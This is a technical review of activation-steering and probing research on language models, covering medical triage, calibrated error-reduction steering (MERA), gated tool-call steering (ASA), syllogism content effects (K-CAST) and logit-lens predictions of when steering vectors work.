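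The keyword search missed many good replies. According to the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message, so the models often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the keyword list. A refined search raised Qwen's sensitivity to 72.9%, so about half of its 79 "misses" had apparently recommended action in other words. Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, where a sensible reply may not mention urgent care at all. The flaw can also bias the steering results, although Basu and colleagues argue that scoring steered and unsteered replies in the same way prevents this. An intervention that only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would count as correcting an error.

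### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen's activations to tell hazards from benign cases. The best probe, at layer 23 of 28, had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted Qwen's sensitivity of 45.1% from that figure and reported a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

AUROC and sensitivity aren't directly comparable, because AUROC covers all possible thresholds while sensitivity depends on one. Any system can raise its sensitivity by flagging more cases as emergencies. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold so that its specificity was also 84.4%, then compare the two sensitivities.

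The probe's accuracy at layer 23, 96.25% or 15 errors in 400 cases, allows a rough version of this comparison. If all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe found 129 of 144 hazards (89.6%) with no false alarms. If all were false alarms, it found every hazard with a specificity of 94.1%. Whatever the mix of errors, the probe was at least 89.6% sensitive and raised fewer false alarms than Qwen. Allowing it as many false alarms as Qwen could only increase its sensitivity, so the gap in sensitivity at equal numbers of false alarms is between 44 and 55 points. The published figure of 53 falls in this range largely by chance. With the refined keyword search, the gap shrinks to between 17 and 27 points.

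#### Which half a case came from

A larger problem is that the probe may be picking up where a case came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. Suppose a classifier knows nothing about medicine and gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. With ties between a hazard and a benign case counting as half, its AUROC is

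(132/144 × 188/256) + ½ × (132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256) = 0.673 + 0.152 ≈ 0.83.

Invented vignettes and real messages probably differ in length, tone and tidiness, so a probe could easily learn to tell them apart. Calculating the AUROC separately for each half would remove this advantage, but the appendix gives each layer's AUROC only for all 400 cases together.

The probe made only 15 errors, while calling every physician-written vignette a hazard and every real message benign would produce 80. Even if all 15 errors were among the vignettes, the probe classified at least 92.5% of the vignettes correctly, compared with 66% for calling every vignette a hazard. So it did distinguish hazards from benign cases among the vignettes. It may not have done so among the real messages. Only 12 of those 200 were hazards, so a probe that missed every one could still have made just 15 errors overall.

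Much of the probe's signal may come from words such as "bleeding" or "overdose", so a high AUROC does not show that the model represented the case as dangerous. The AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest layer tested, and later layers added less than 0.02. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone would show how much the model's processing contributes.

### Four attempts at correction

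The table shows the main results for the hazards. Basu and colleagues tested concept steering only on the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Model | Misses corrected | Detections damaged | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high natural value | Steerling | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
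| Sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| "Patching" vector, α = 1 | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| "Patching" vector, α = 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, α = 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Separator vector, α = 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random vector, α = 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random vector, α = 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

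#### Concept bottleneck steering

A *concept bottleneck* model makes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can name. Steerling is one such model, with 33,732 labelled concepts that each have their own vector. After the last transformer layer, it gives each of these concepts an activation between 0 and 1 and sums their vectors, weighted by activation. It then adds contributions from about 100,000 unlabelled concepts and a remainder, and multiplies the total by its output matrix. Changing one concept's activation therefore raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others by predictable amounts.

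For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts whose average activation had differed most in the other cases, and set all 20 to the same value at every token. The setting they list as best, 0, switches the hazard concepts off. It corrected 20% of the misses and damaged 53% of the detections. Intervening on random concepts instead corrected more of the misses (31%) but also damaged more of the detections (62%).

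The random result suggests that something other than the concepts was changing the replies. The average concept had an activation of about 0.0001, so setting 20 random ones to 0 should have made almost no difference. Guide Labs' *Steerling* documentation also says that only the most active concepts enter the sum. Yet 55 of the 132 classifications changed. If Steerling had written a new reply to each case, with its usual 36% chance of detection, it would have corrected about 36% of the misses and lost 64% of the detections, which is close to what happened with the random concepts. Steerling's replies probably vary between runs, or depend on tiny numerical differences, so the right baseline would be a second run without steering.

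Steerling was also a poor candidate for correction. It is a base model (Nguyen, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, 2026), so it had not been trained to follow instructions like those in the triage prompt. Its detection of emergencies was near chance, so it may have had little relevant knowledge for a correction to draw on.

Basu and colleagues instead blame the sparsity of the concept layer, in which 99.92% of activations were below 0.01, and infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. But the other 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27 per case, and a sparse layer is supposed to work with only a few active concepts at a time. Guide Labs reports in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the labelled ones could still matter little. The concept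 library also came from web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), although Basu and colleagues describe it as a medical atlas.

Steerling's makers, Madsen and colleagues, steer it differently. They add a concept's vector at many layers before the bottleneck, so that later layers can respond to it, and calibrate the strength for each concept. In Nguyen's test on 100 concepts, steering raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell by 16%. This shows that Steerling's concepts can change what it writes about, but the makers' method has not yet been tested on the harder task of recognising that a patient needs an ambulance.

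#### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of *features*, only a few of which should be active at once. Each feature has a vector, and the autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up these vectors, weighted by the features' values. To steer the model, researchers set a feature to a new value. The standard procedure, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use in *Steering LLMs?*, also adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not rebuild. The net change to the activation is then the feature's vector times the change in its value.

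Basu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the strongest of these to their average value in detected hazards, or to twice that value, changed none of the 144 classifications.

They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That seems unlikely, because a random vector of length 1, added to the same model at a later layer, changed 14 classifications. An edit that was very small, or that never reached the model because of a software fault, would explain the result better. Increasing the edit's strength until the model's text broke down would have ruled out a fault.

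The edit was probably small, because the features were associated with hazards and the missed cases also contained hazards. The probe made only 15 errors, so it correctly classified at least 64 of the 79 cases that Qwen missed. The hazard features were therefore probably already active in most of these cases, and setting them to their average in detected hazards would have changed little. Features that differ between detected and missed hazards would be a better choice.

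The autoencoder was also poor. It was trained on 62,662 token activations from these same cases, fewer than four per feature. Basu and colleagues say no pretrained autoencoder was available for Qwen, but Neuronpedia's *Qwen2.5-7B-IT* (2025), a page on a site that hosts such tools, lists one that Andy Arditi released in September 2025. Arditi's autoencoder learned about 131,000 features from 500 million activations, or nearly 4,000 per feature. The study's autoencoder also left 1,455 features active per token, whereas those in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection from Qwen's developers, allow 50 or 100. With so many active at once, each feature is less likely to represent one recognisable concept. Steering may still be possible, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that less sparse autoencoders could steer too.

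Well-chosen features can have large effects. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, kept those that appeared able to influence the output, and tuned the steering strength for each. On a benchmark that scores whether a model brings a given concept into its answers, this method came close to a light form of fine-tuning but fell well short of asking for the concept in the prompt. Interpretability is a poor guide to usefulness for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between the two across 90 autoencoders. *CorrSteer* (2025) instead selects features whose activity during generation correlates with good outcomes, then amplifies them to test whether outcomes improve.

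The evidence for correcting errors is mixed. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model slipped into Chinese while answering in English, and suppressing a single Chinese-language feature stopped it. Reasoning has been harder to improve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three supposed reasoning features, one at a time, in a model with 12 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. A feature can plausibly switch a language on or off, but the right answer to a science question differs each time. Triage may fall between the two in difficulty, because a general push towards caution could correct many missed emergencies.

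#### The logit lens and two nearly identical vectors

The *logit lens* applies a model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words that activation makes most likely. Basu and colleagues used it to look for words such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance" in Qwen. At the last layer, these words had an average rank of 13,380 out of about 152,000, even in cases where Qwen went on to detect the hazard. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen represents hazards in a distributed way. A simpler reading is that Qwen was not about to write any of these words at the position they examined, since few replies begin with them.

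The lens only reads activations, so Basu and colleagues paired it with fixed additive steering. They call this activation patching, though that term usually means an interchange intervention. They subtracted the mean activation for missed hazards from the mean for detected hazards, scaled the difference to length 1 and added it at layer 22, where the two groups differed most.

The fourth method, the *truthfulness separator vector*, uses the same formula one layer later, so the two are effectively one method tested at neighbouring layers. As expected, they gave similar results, with no net gain at α = 1 and gains of 11 and 10 at α = 5. The study includes no interchange intervention.

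At α = 10, the separator vector corrected 19 misses and caused 4 new ones, raising sensitivity from 45.1% to 55.6%. An exact test on these 23 changes gives p ≈ 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the fact that α = 10 was the best of a few strengths tried. The random vector did worse at α = 5, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing it at α = 10. That was also the largest strength they tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

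It is less clear how much of this gain reflects better triage. The counts cover only hazards, so a vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone would also do well on them. Ruling this out would require checking whether false alarms also rose among the 256 benign cases. The vector may also reflect differences in wording, because about half of the "misses" used to define it were replies that the keyword search had failed to recognise. The formula in the appendix averages over all detected and missed hazards, so each case seems to have helped build the vector that Basu and colleagues then tested on it. This could make the vector look better than it would on new patients.

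### From these tests to inference-time methods in general

Basu and colleagues conclude that current interpretability methods cannot reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into corrected outputs, and suggest that this gap may be a fundamental property of *autoregressive* models, which write one token after another. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. The separator vector left 76% of Qwen's misses uncorrected, and none of the methods came close to matching the probe. But the autoencoder test is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, and the concept test used Steerling, which could barely do the task. Steerling also isn't fully autoregressive, since it fills in the tokens within each block of text in order of confidence. The main evidence for the general claim is therefore one vector formula in one autoregressive model. That vector gave no net benefit at low strength,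 much like the vectors in Liu's MedQA tests, and a modest benefit at high strength.

The study also never steered with the direction that gave near-perfect detection. The separator vector, which distinguishes detected from missed hazards, had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction from benign cases to hazards. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested steering with the detection direction on models that invent facts about people or things that don't exist. A linear probe separated real from fake names perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding its direction made the inventions worse. A different direction, associated with refusing to answer, changed the behaviour, though it was a weak detector. The cosine between the detecting and steering directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. This is better evidence than the triage study that a direction can be excellent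 for detection and useless for correction. It also shows that when steering with one vector fails, another may still work.

Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. This would avoid the problem of steering, but a hospital would need to know how many emergencies the probe catches among real messages. The study's 12 real hazards are too few to estimate that.

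## Reasoning and tool-use errors: linear steering that adapts to each input

The medical and triage studies mostly added the same vector to every input, including inputs the model already handled correctly. Other methods use a probe to determine, for each input, whether to add a vector, with which sign and how strongly. These methods have reduced errors in classification, tool use and logical reasoning, sometimes substantially, with vectors no more complicated than those that failed in the medical and triage studies.

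### The smallest shift that lowers an error score

Suppose a linear probe estimates the model's error as w·h, and we want to lower this score to a threshold θ while moving the activation h as little as possible. Any shift v is the sum of a multiple of w, say a·w, and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part makes the shift longer without changing the score, so the smallest shift doesn't have one. The rest changes the score by a‖w‖². If the score is already at or below θ, the best shift is zero. Otherwise a‖w‖² must equal θ − w·h, so

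v = (θ − w·h) w / ‖w‖².

For example, let w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and θ = 5. The score is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the shift is −0.2 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), with a score of 5. For h = (1, 1), the score is 7 and the shift is (−0.24, −0.32), in the same direction but 0.4 times as long. For h = (1, 0), the score is 3 and the activation does not change.

The rule therefore steers in a fixed direction and varies only the amount. The cut-off at θ still makes it nonlinear. Other nonlinear methods, which researchers have tried on false answers and behavioural traits, also vary the direction.

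This shift is the core of MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), which Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* The paper's main formula matches the derivation. A shorter version in the same paper multiplies w by max(0, (θ − w·h)/‖w‖²), which has the wrong sign. In the first example it gives max(0, −0.2) = 0, so it would leave the high error score unchanged, and it would raise the score of (1, 0) from 3 to 5. This is probably a misprint, since replacing max with min fixes it.

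The formula guarantees a lower probe score, but not a better answer. If the probe reads a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, the score will fall and the output will stay the same. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a similar formula to push a probe's estimated probability to 0.9999 and counts reaching that target as a success. That criterion doesn't establish whether steering helps, which requires checking the model's answers.

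### Calibration and abstention in MERA

MERA records a model's activations on up to 3,000 labelled questions and its error on each, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives the right label. It then fits one linear probe per layer to predict this error from the activations. When the model answers a new question, MERA checks the predicted error at every layer and token position. Wherever it exceeds a threshold θ, MERA applies the smallest shift to the activations that lowers the predicted error to θ.

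To choose θ, Hedström and colleagues tried ten values on a separate calibration set of 210 or 250 questions. A value qualified only if it raised accuracy by more than

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N),

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. MERA uses the qualifying value with the largest gain. If none qualifies, it abstains and leaves the model unsteered on the whole task.

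Hedström and colleagues describe this procedure as provably non-degrading. Their proof assumes that the calibration questions and later questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the score on each question lies between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, steering does not lower average accuracy on that task, with probability at least 1 − δ. MERA may still change individual correct answers to wrong ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover other tasks or questions from a different distribution. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that steering might harm the model's general abilities.

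With K = 10, N = 250 and δ = 0.01, the required gain is 12.3 percentage points. A strict guarantee would need about 25 points, because steering can change the score on a question by −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide as the proof assumes. The experiments don't seem to have applied even the smaller margin consistently. One Gemma model already had 90% accuracy on a sentiment task, so it could gain at most 10 points, yet MERA steered it and raised its accuracy by 1.6 points.

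#### Gains and a possible shortcut

Hedström and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B on five tasks: detecting spam text messages, answering yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, classifying the sentiment of financial text, and answering two sets of four-option MMLU questions. They scored each task both by the label the model favoured immediately after the prompt and by the first label in its reply. In one table, accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 combinations of model, task and scoring method, stayed the same in 34 and fell slightly in 2. A second table of the same results shows losses of up to 4 points in a few combinations that the first lists as unchanged.

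The baselines were a prompt that told the model to think before answering, a difference of means, and the unscaled weights of two kinds of probe. Their effects were erratic. For example, adding the weights of a probe for correctness removed a net 88% of the base Llama model's errors on the spam task under one scoring method, but reduced its accuracy to zero under the other. With MERA's calibration, the same direction changed nothing under either method.

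Some of MERA's largest gains may come from models learning to give the most common answer. In the yes-or-no task, 67.5% of the right answers are "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 67.5%. The six models started with accuracies from 33% to 64% under the first scoring method, and with MERA all six ended between 66% and 70%. The spam results look similar. Several unsteered models scored exactly 10.8% and another scored exactly 89.2%, which suggests that each gave the same label every time. The three models that improved under the first scoring method ended at 88% or 89%.

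If this is what happened, MERA mainly corrected a bias towards the rarer label and didn't help the models tell the cases apart. Separate accuracies for each label would show whether this is so. Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating with a metric that is less sensitive to unequal classes, which would also reduce the gain from this shortcut. The shortcut can't explain every gain, though. On the sentiment task, the instruction-tuned Qwen model rose from 7% to 72%, while always choosing the most common label would score only 55%.

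In an outside comparison, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used MERA to reduce toxic text. MERA improved on an older steering method, but for the same reduction in toxicity, it usually preserved less of the models' MMLU accuracy than the paper's own adaptive method.

### Tool calls that the model fails to make

A language model can use outside programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a request in a fixed format. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that often fail to write this request when they need a tool. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt separated prompts that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.9996. Yet the published rates imply that the model called a tool for only 11 of the 96 test prompts that needed one, and for 14 of the 96 that didn't.

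ASA (activation steering adapter) changes one activation, at the last token of the prompt in layer 18. A classifier first assigns the prompt to mathematics, code, search or translation. ASA then forms a vector u by adding the difference of means for that domain to a multiple of the difference of means for all domains. Finally, a probe estimates the probability p that the prompt needs a tool, and the new activation is h + gαu, where

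- g = 1 if p > τ,
- g = −1 if p < 1 − τ,
- g = 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose the confidence threshold τ from values between 0.5 and 0.7. ASA adds the vector, subtracts it or does nothing. Unlike MERA, it doesn't make the shift larger when the probe's score is more extreme.

The table shows the results at α = 4, the largest strength tested on this model. The percentage in the last column is the share of calls that named a permitted tool.

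| Version | Needed calls made, of 96 | Unneeded calls made, of 96 | Correct tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 96% |
| Full ASA | 34 | 5 | 74% |
| No gate | 35 | 48 | 72% |
| Random vector | 10 | 8 | 94% |
| Vector for all domains only | 38 | 8 | 70% |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 | 63% |

ASA raised the F1 score, which combines the share of needed tool calls that the model made and the share of its calls that were needed, from 0.18 to 0.50. Without the gate, steering produced almost the same number of needed calls, but also 48 unneeded ones. The gate reduced these to 5, fewer than the unsteered model made, because it subtracts the vector when the probe indicates that no tool is needed. With a random vector, the number of needed calls didn't rise.

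Full ASA still missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, even though the probe could recognise nearly all of them. The calls it added were also less reliable. The share with a correct tool name fell from 96% to 74%, and the share in a valid format fell from 100% to either 88% or 95%, depending on which table is used. The number of needed calls that were also usable rose from about 10 to 27.

The method did better on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, raising the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.80 with the best steering strength for each domain. Steering had no effect on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which never called a tool. The near-perfect AUROC may also overstate what the models represent. Wang and colleagues used filtering rules to assemble the prompts from public datasets, so the probe could partly be detecting traces of that filtering, as in the triage study.

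The output of a probe this accurate can be used more directly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicted the need for a tool in six models with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, then inserted a short sentence into the model's output to guide its decision. When *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) steered five models towards using tools more often, their task performance mostly fell, so more calls are not always better.

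### Believable arguments that are invalid

"All students read" and "some readers are professors" don't imply that some students are professors. Language models often accept invalid arguments like this because the conclusion is believable, and reject valid arguments with strange conclusions. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this *content effect* in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They generated about 16,000 arguments in which validity and believability varied independently, and asked eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether each was valid.

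Valentino and colleagues first tried a fixed vector, the mean activation for right judgments minus the mean for wrong ones. It improved the balance between accuracy and content effect (an average of accuracy differences between types of argument) in six of the eight models when the prompt contained no worked examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6% and the content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4 points. But this model did best when they subtracted the vector, which should have moved it towards wrong judgments.

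This appears to be because the vector mostly controls which answer the model gives. Adding it generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. A fixed vector can therefore help a model that gives one answer too often. But if a model both accepts invalid arguments and rejects valid ones, correcting one kind of error makes the other worse, as with the two points that needed shifts in opposite directions.

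K-CAST solves this by choosing the sign separately for each argument. It compares the current activation with stored activations from 2,400 training arguments and finds the k with the highest cosine similarity. If most of these came from valid arguments, it sets y = 1; otherwise, it sets y = −1. The new activation is h − yαv, so K-CAST pushes towards "valid" when y is 1 and towards "invalid" when y is −1. An earlier method, CAST, compares the current activation with one average activation per class instead of individual examples.

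Valentino and colleagues tested both methods on the two models that a fixed vector had not helped:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | None | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The gain of 14.8 points on Llama is large for 2,400 test arguments, but much of it comes from the gate. The model's task is to judge whether an argument is valid, and K-CAST makes that same judgment with a separate classifier, then steers the model toward the classifier's answer. Valentino and colleagues don't report the classifier's own accuracy. If it exceeds 92.6%, using its answers directly would work better than steering. The result still shows that a single steering vector can shift the model's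 judgment toward either "valid" or "invalid", which is more than the triage vectors achieved.

Valentino and colleagues measured side effects only for fixed vectors, and on different models from those used to test K-CAST. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2 to 9% on English and by up to 12% on Chinese. On another test of deductive reasoning, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in one model and fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in another. K-CAST could behave differently on ordinary text, where there is no argument to classify but the nearest neighbours still determine the sign of the steering.

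Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found that such a gate can fail on a different task. They built a version that turned steering on or off at each token and applied it to identifying logical fallacies. It steered on 98% of tokens, so it acted almost like a fixed vector, and it made both models they tested worse. The stored activations came from short concluding sentences, and the gate did not work well on the different text in the task. This was not an exact replication, since the original K-CAST chooses the sign once, at the end of the prompt. When Cho and Kweon used matching syllogisms for both the stored activations and the test, and removed the direction for believability, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one correct answer out of 40.

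### Calibration, direction or a short decision

Calibration and gating have the most direct support as reasons why these methods worked. Removing ASA's gate caused many unneeded tool calls, and MERA's calibration prevented most of the damage that uncalibrated vectors did. The evidence is stronger for preventing damage than for producing corrections, since ASA made no more needed calls with its gate than without it. Sadeghi and Becker also tested gating, using a vector that makes a model say it doesn't know. They steered only the questions that a probe flagged, which protected right answers. But only one of their three models met the standard they had set in advance of keeping at least 80% of the useful abstentions while at least halving the unwanted ones.

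Gated steering has to intervene at the right time as well as detect errors. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model to spend less time doubting its work, and used a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 to leave useful doubts alone. This didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and length. Only 1.8% of the doubts had turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the probe had to find very rare events. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which used text messages to correct AI agents, the best predictors of whether an agent would fail were not the best at locating the step where it needed help. Liu's probe-controlled steering on MedQA also gave no convincing gain, and it faced a similar problem because the probe had to judge unfinished answers.

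ASA's random vector shows that the choice of direction matters too, but the triage cases and the invented names showed that a clean signal isn't enough. The intended direction also isn't always the best one. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used gated steering to stop an agent from asking unnecessary questions, and reduced its failures by 74 to 83% in three runs with a Qwen model. But in another setting, a control vector for writing style worked better than the vector for the behaviour itself.

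No study has varied only the length of the response to test whether short decisions are easier to correct. A short answer isn't sufficient, since MERA raised accuracy in only 3 of 24 combinations on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. There is some evidence that long reasoning can be steered. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adjusted selected neurons only when a classifier predicted that the model would fail, and accuracy rose on all ten mathematics and coding benchmarks tested. The gains of 13 and 14 points on two sets of competition problems amount to three more problems solved in each, and the gain on a larger set of 500 problems was 1.6 points. *ChainSearch* (2026), by contrast, found no consistent improvement at any strength from steering along correctness directions in a synthetic reasoning task.

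Another explanation, not yet tested, is that the number of possible answers matters more than the length of the response. When there are only two answers, predicting an error also identifies the right answer, and a single vector with the right sign can push the model towards it. With four answers, predicting an error rules out only one. MERA's gains fit this explanation, with accuracy rising in 15 of 24 combinations with two labels, 6 of 12 with three, and 3 of 24 with four. But the tasks with fewer labels also had less balanced classes, so favouring the most common label could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with equally common labels would separate the two explanations.

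## Twenty-four simple concepts: predicting when a fixed vector will work

In the studies so far, researchers found out whether a vector worked by trying it. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tries to predict this with the logit lens. Billa argues that if the lens already gives the right answer at some layer, adding a vector at that layer should be able to change the answer.

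The tasks are short completions such as "Paris is the capital of", and every right answer is a single token. At each layer, Billa computes a *linear accessibility profile* with these main parts:

- A_lin is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right token first in the whole vocabulary.
- A_mlp is the same share after a small neural network f has changed the activation from h to h + f(h). Billa trains this network on 80% of the prompts to make the right token come first.
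- The *probe gap* is A_mlp − A_lin.

The profile also records how strongly small random pushes change the output, which Billa uses mostly to explain failures.

To steer, Billa picks a target answer and takes the difference of means, d, between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Billa then adds d to the other prompts and measures ΔP, the change in the target's probability. The target is the wrong answer to those prompts, so a high ΔP means that the vector can control the answer, but not necessarily that it can correct a wrong one.

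### Alignment with the output matrix

Let C(h) be the scores that the logit lens gives to every token, which it computes by normalising h and multiplying by the output matrix. Billa's explanation relies on the approximation

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

If this holds, adding d raises the target's score by the amount C(d) assigns to it. When the lens gives the right answer for both groups of prompts, the target should score high on the first group's mean activation and low on the second's, so the difference between the two means should point towards the target token.

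The approximation is loose, because the usual normalisation divides an activation by its length (up to a constant). Doubling d therefore leaves C(d) unchanged. Keeping track of the lengths gives an exact formula:

C(h + d) = (‖h‖ / ‖h + d‖) C(h) + (‖d‖ / ‖h + d‖) C(d).

If d is perpendicular to h and a tenth as long, C(d) has a weight of only about 0.1, so the vector's length matters as well as its direction. Both formulas also ignore the layers between the steered activation and the output. This is acceptable near the end of the model, but if the vector is added at an early layer, the remaining layers can greatly change its effect.

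### What the scores predicted

Billa first compared five mixed families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. A_lin did not predict which families were easier to steer (rank correlation 0.18, p = 0.54). These figures imply about 14 data points for only five families, so the comparison probably pooled several models. Billa attributes the weak correlation to differences between the families in the number of possible answers, the number of target prompts and the format.

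To remove these differences, Billa built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about 22 items per answer and consistent templates. Billa could test steering for 24 of them on Gemma-2-2B and 23 on each of Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between a concept's highest A_lin at any layer and its largest ΔP was now between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models. The table shows some of the results for Gemma.

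| Possible answers | Highest A_lin | Largest ΔP | Target's rank in C(d) | Length of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia | 0.411 | +0.198 | 3 | 112.5 |
| solid, liquid | 0.210 | +0.146 | 1 | 117.2 |
| singular, plural | 0.142 | +0.050 | 1 | 38.4 |
| even, odd | 0.265 | +0.006 | 15,198 | 13.9 |
| natural, artificial | 0.000 | +0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 |

Continents are the clearest success. On Llama, their A_lin was about 0.7 and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points. Billa contrasts them with parity, citing a peak A_lin of 0.02, presumably from another model. On Gemma, parity scored higher than "solid, liquid", but steering hardly affected it. "Odd" ranked about 15,000th in C(d), so the parity vector did not point towards it. That vector was also an eighth as long as the one for continents. Testing both at the same length would show how much of the failure was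 due to direction.

Parity can have a moderate A_lin without a useful vector because A_lin counts right answers, and a lens that gave "even" for every number would be right half the time. No concept scored above 0.5 on Gemma, so for any of them the lens could in principle have favoured the same word throughout. Separate scores for each answer would show whether it did.

Many of the 24 concepts had an A_lin near zero and did not respond to steering, which raises the overall correlation. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma. Billa suggests that steering is likely to work above 0.1 and to have a negligible effect below 0.05. On Gemma, steering raised the target's probability by at least 5 points for seven of the 12 concepts above 0.1, and by 0.6 to 3.8 points for the other five. None of the 12 concepts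 below 0.1 gained more than 2.4 points. A_lin was therefore more reliable for ruling out this kind of steering than for predicting its success.

Scores on Gemma predicted steering on Llama almost as well as Llama's own scores did (0.88 against 0.91). Concepts can therefore be screened on a small model, which takes little compute. The result also suggests that A_lin partly measures how naturally the answer words follow the prompts, which would be similar for any model.

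A_lin was also useful for choosing which layer to steer. For the five mixed families on Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best effect at any layer. Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, had almost no effect. But always steering at the second-to-last layer gave 79 to 100% of the best effect, so most of the benefit came from steering late.

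That advice may not extend beyond single-token answers. Billa steered refusals effectively at the middle layers of a small Llama model, but predicted this from how cleanly the vector separated harmful from harmless prompts, not from A_lin.

### Three regimes

Billa uses the profile to sort concepts into three regimes. If A_mlp is low, the model does not yet represent the concept and no steering method can work. If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the concept is nonlinearly encoded, so a difference of means fails but a nonlinear method might succeed. If A_lin is high, a difference of means works.

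The claim about the second regime doesn't follow from the measurements. A low A_lin shows that the output matrix doesn't produce the answer, but another linear map might. For example, a layer could store the answer in coordinates that the output matrix doesn't use, and a later layer could copy it to coordinates that the matrix does use. A_lin would then be zero at the earlier layer, even though a linear probe could recover the answer perfectly there.

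Billa's results with a *tuned lens*, which first uses a learned matrix and constant to translate an activation into the last layer's format, support this. At layer 22 of Gemma, the tuned lens raised accuracy on geography from 26% to 70%. The nonlinear network reached 100% at its best layer, so a linear translation closed much of the gap. A linear probe's accuracy of over 93% at every layer is weaker evidence, because the probe apparently only separated target prompts from the rest, and always answering "the rest" would score 88% on arithmetic and 98% on sequences. The best test would be to train a linear correction on the same prompts as the nonlinear network and compare the two.

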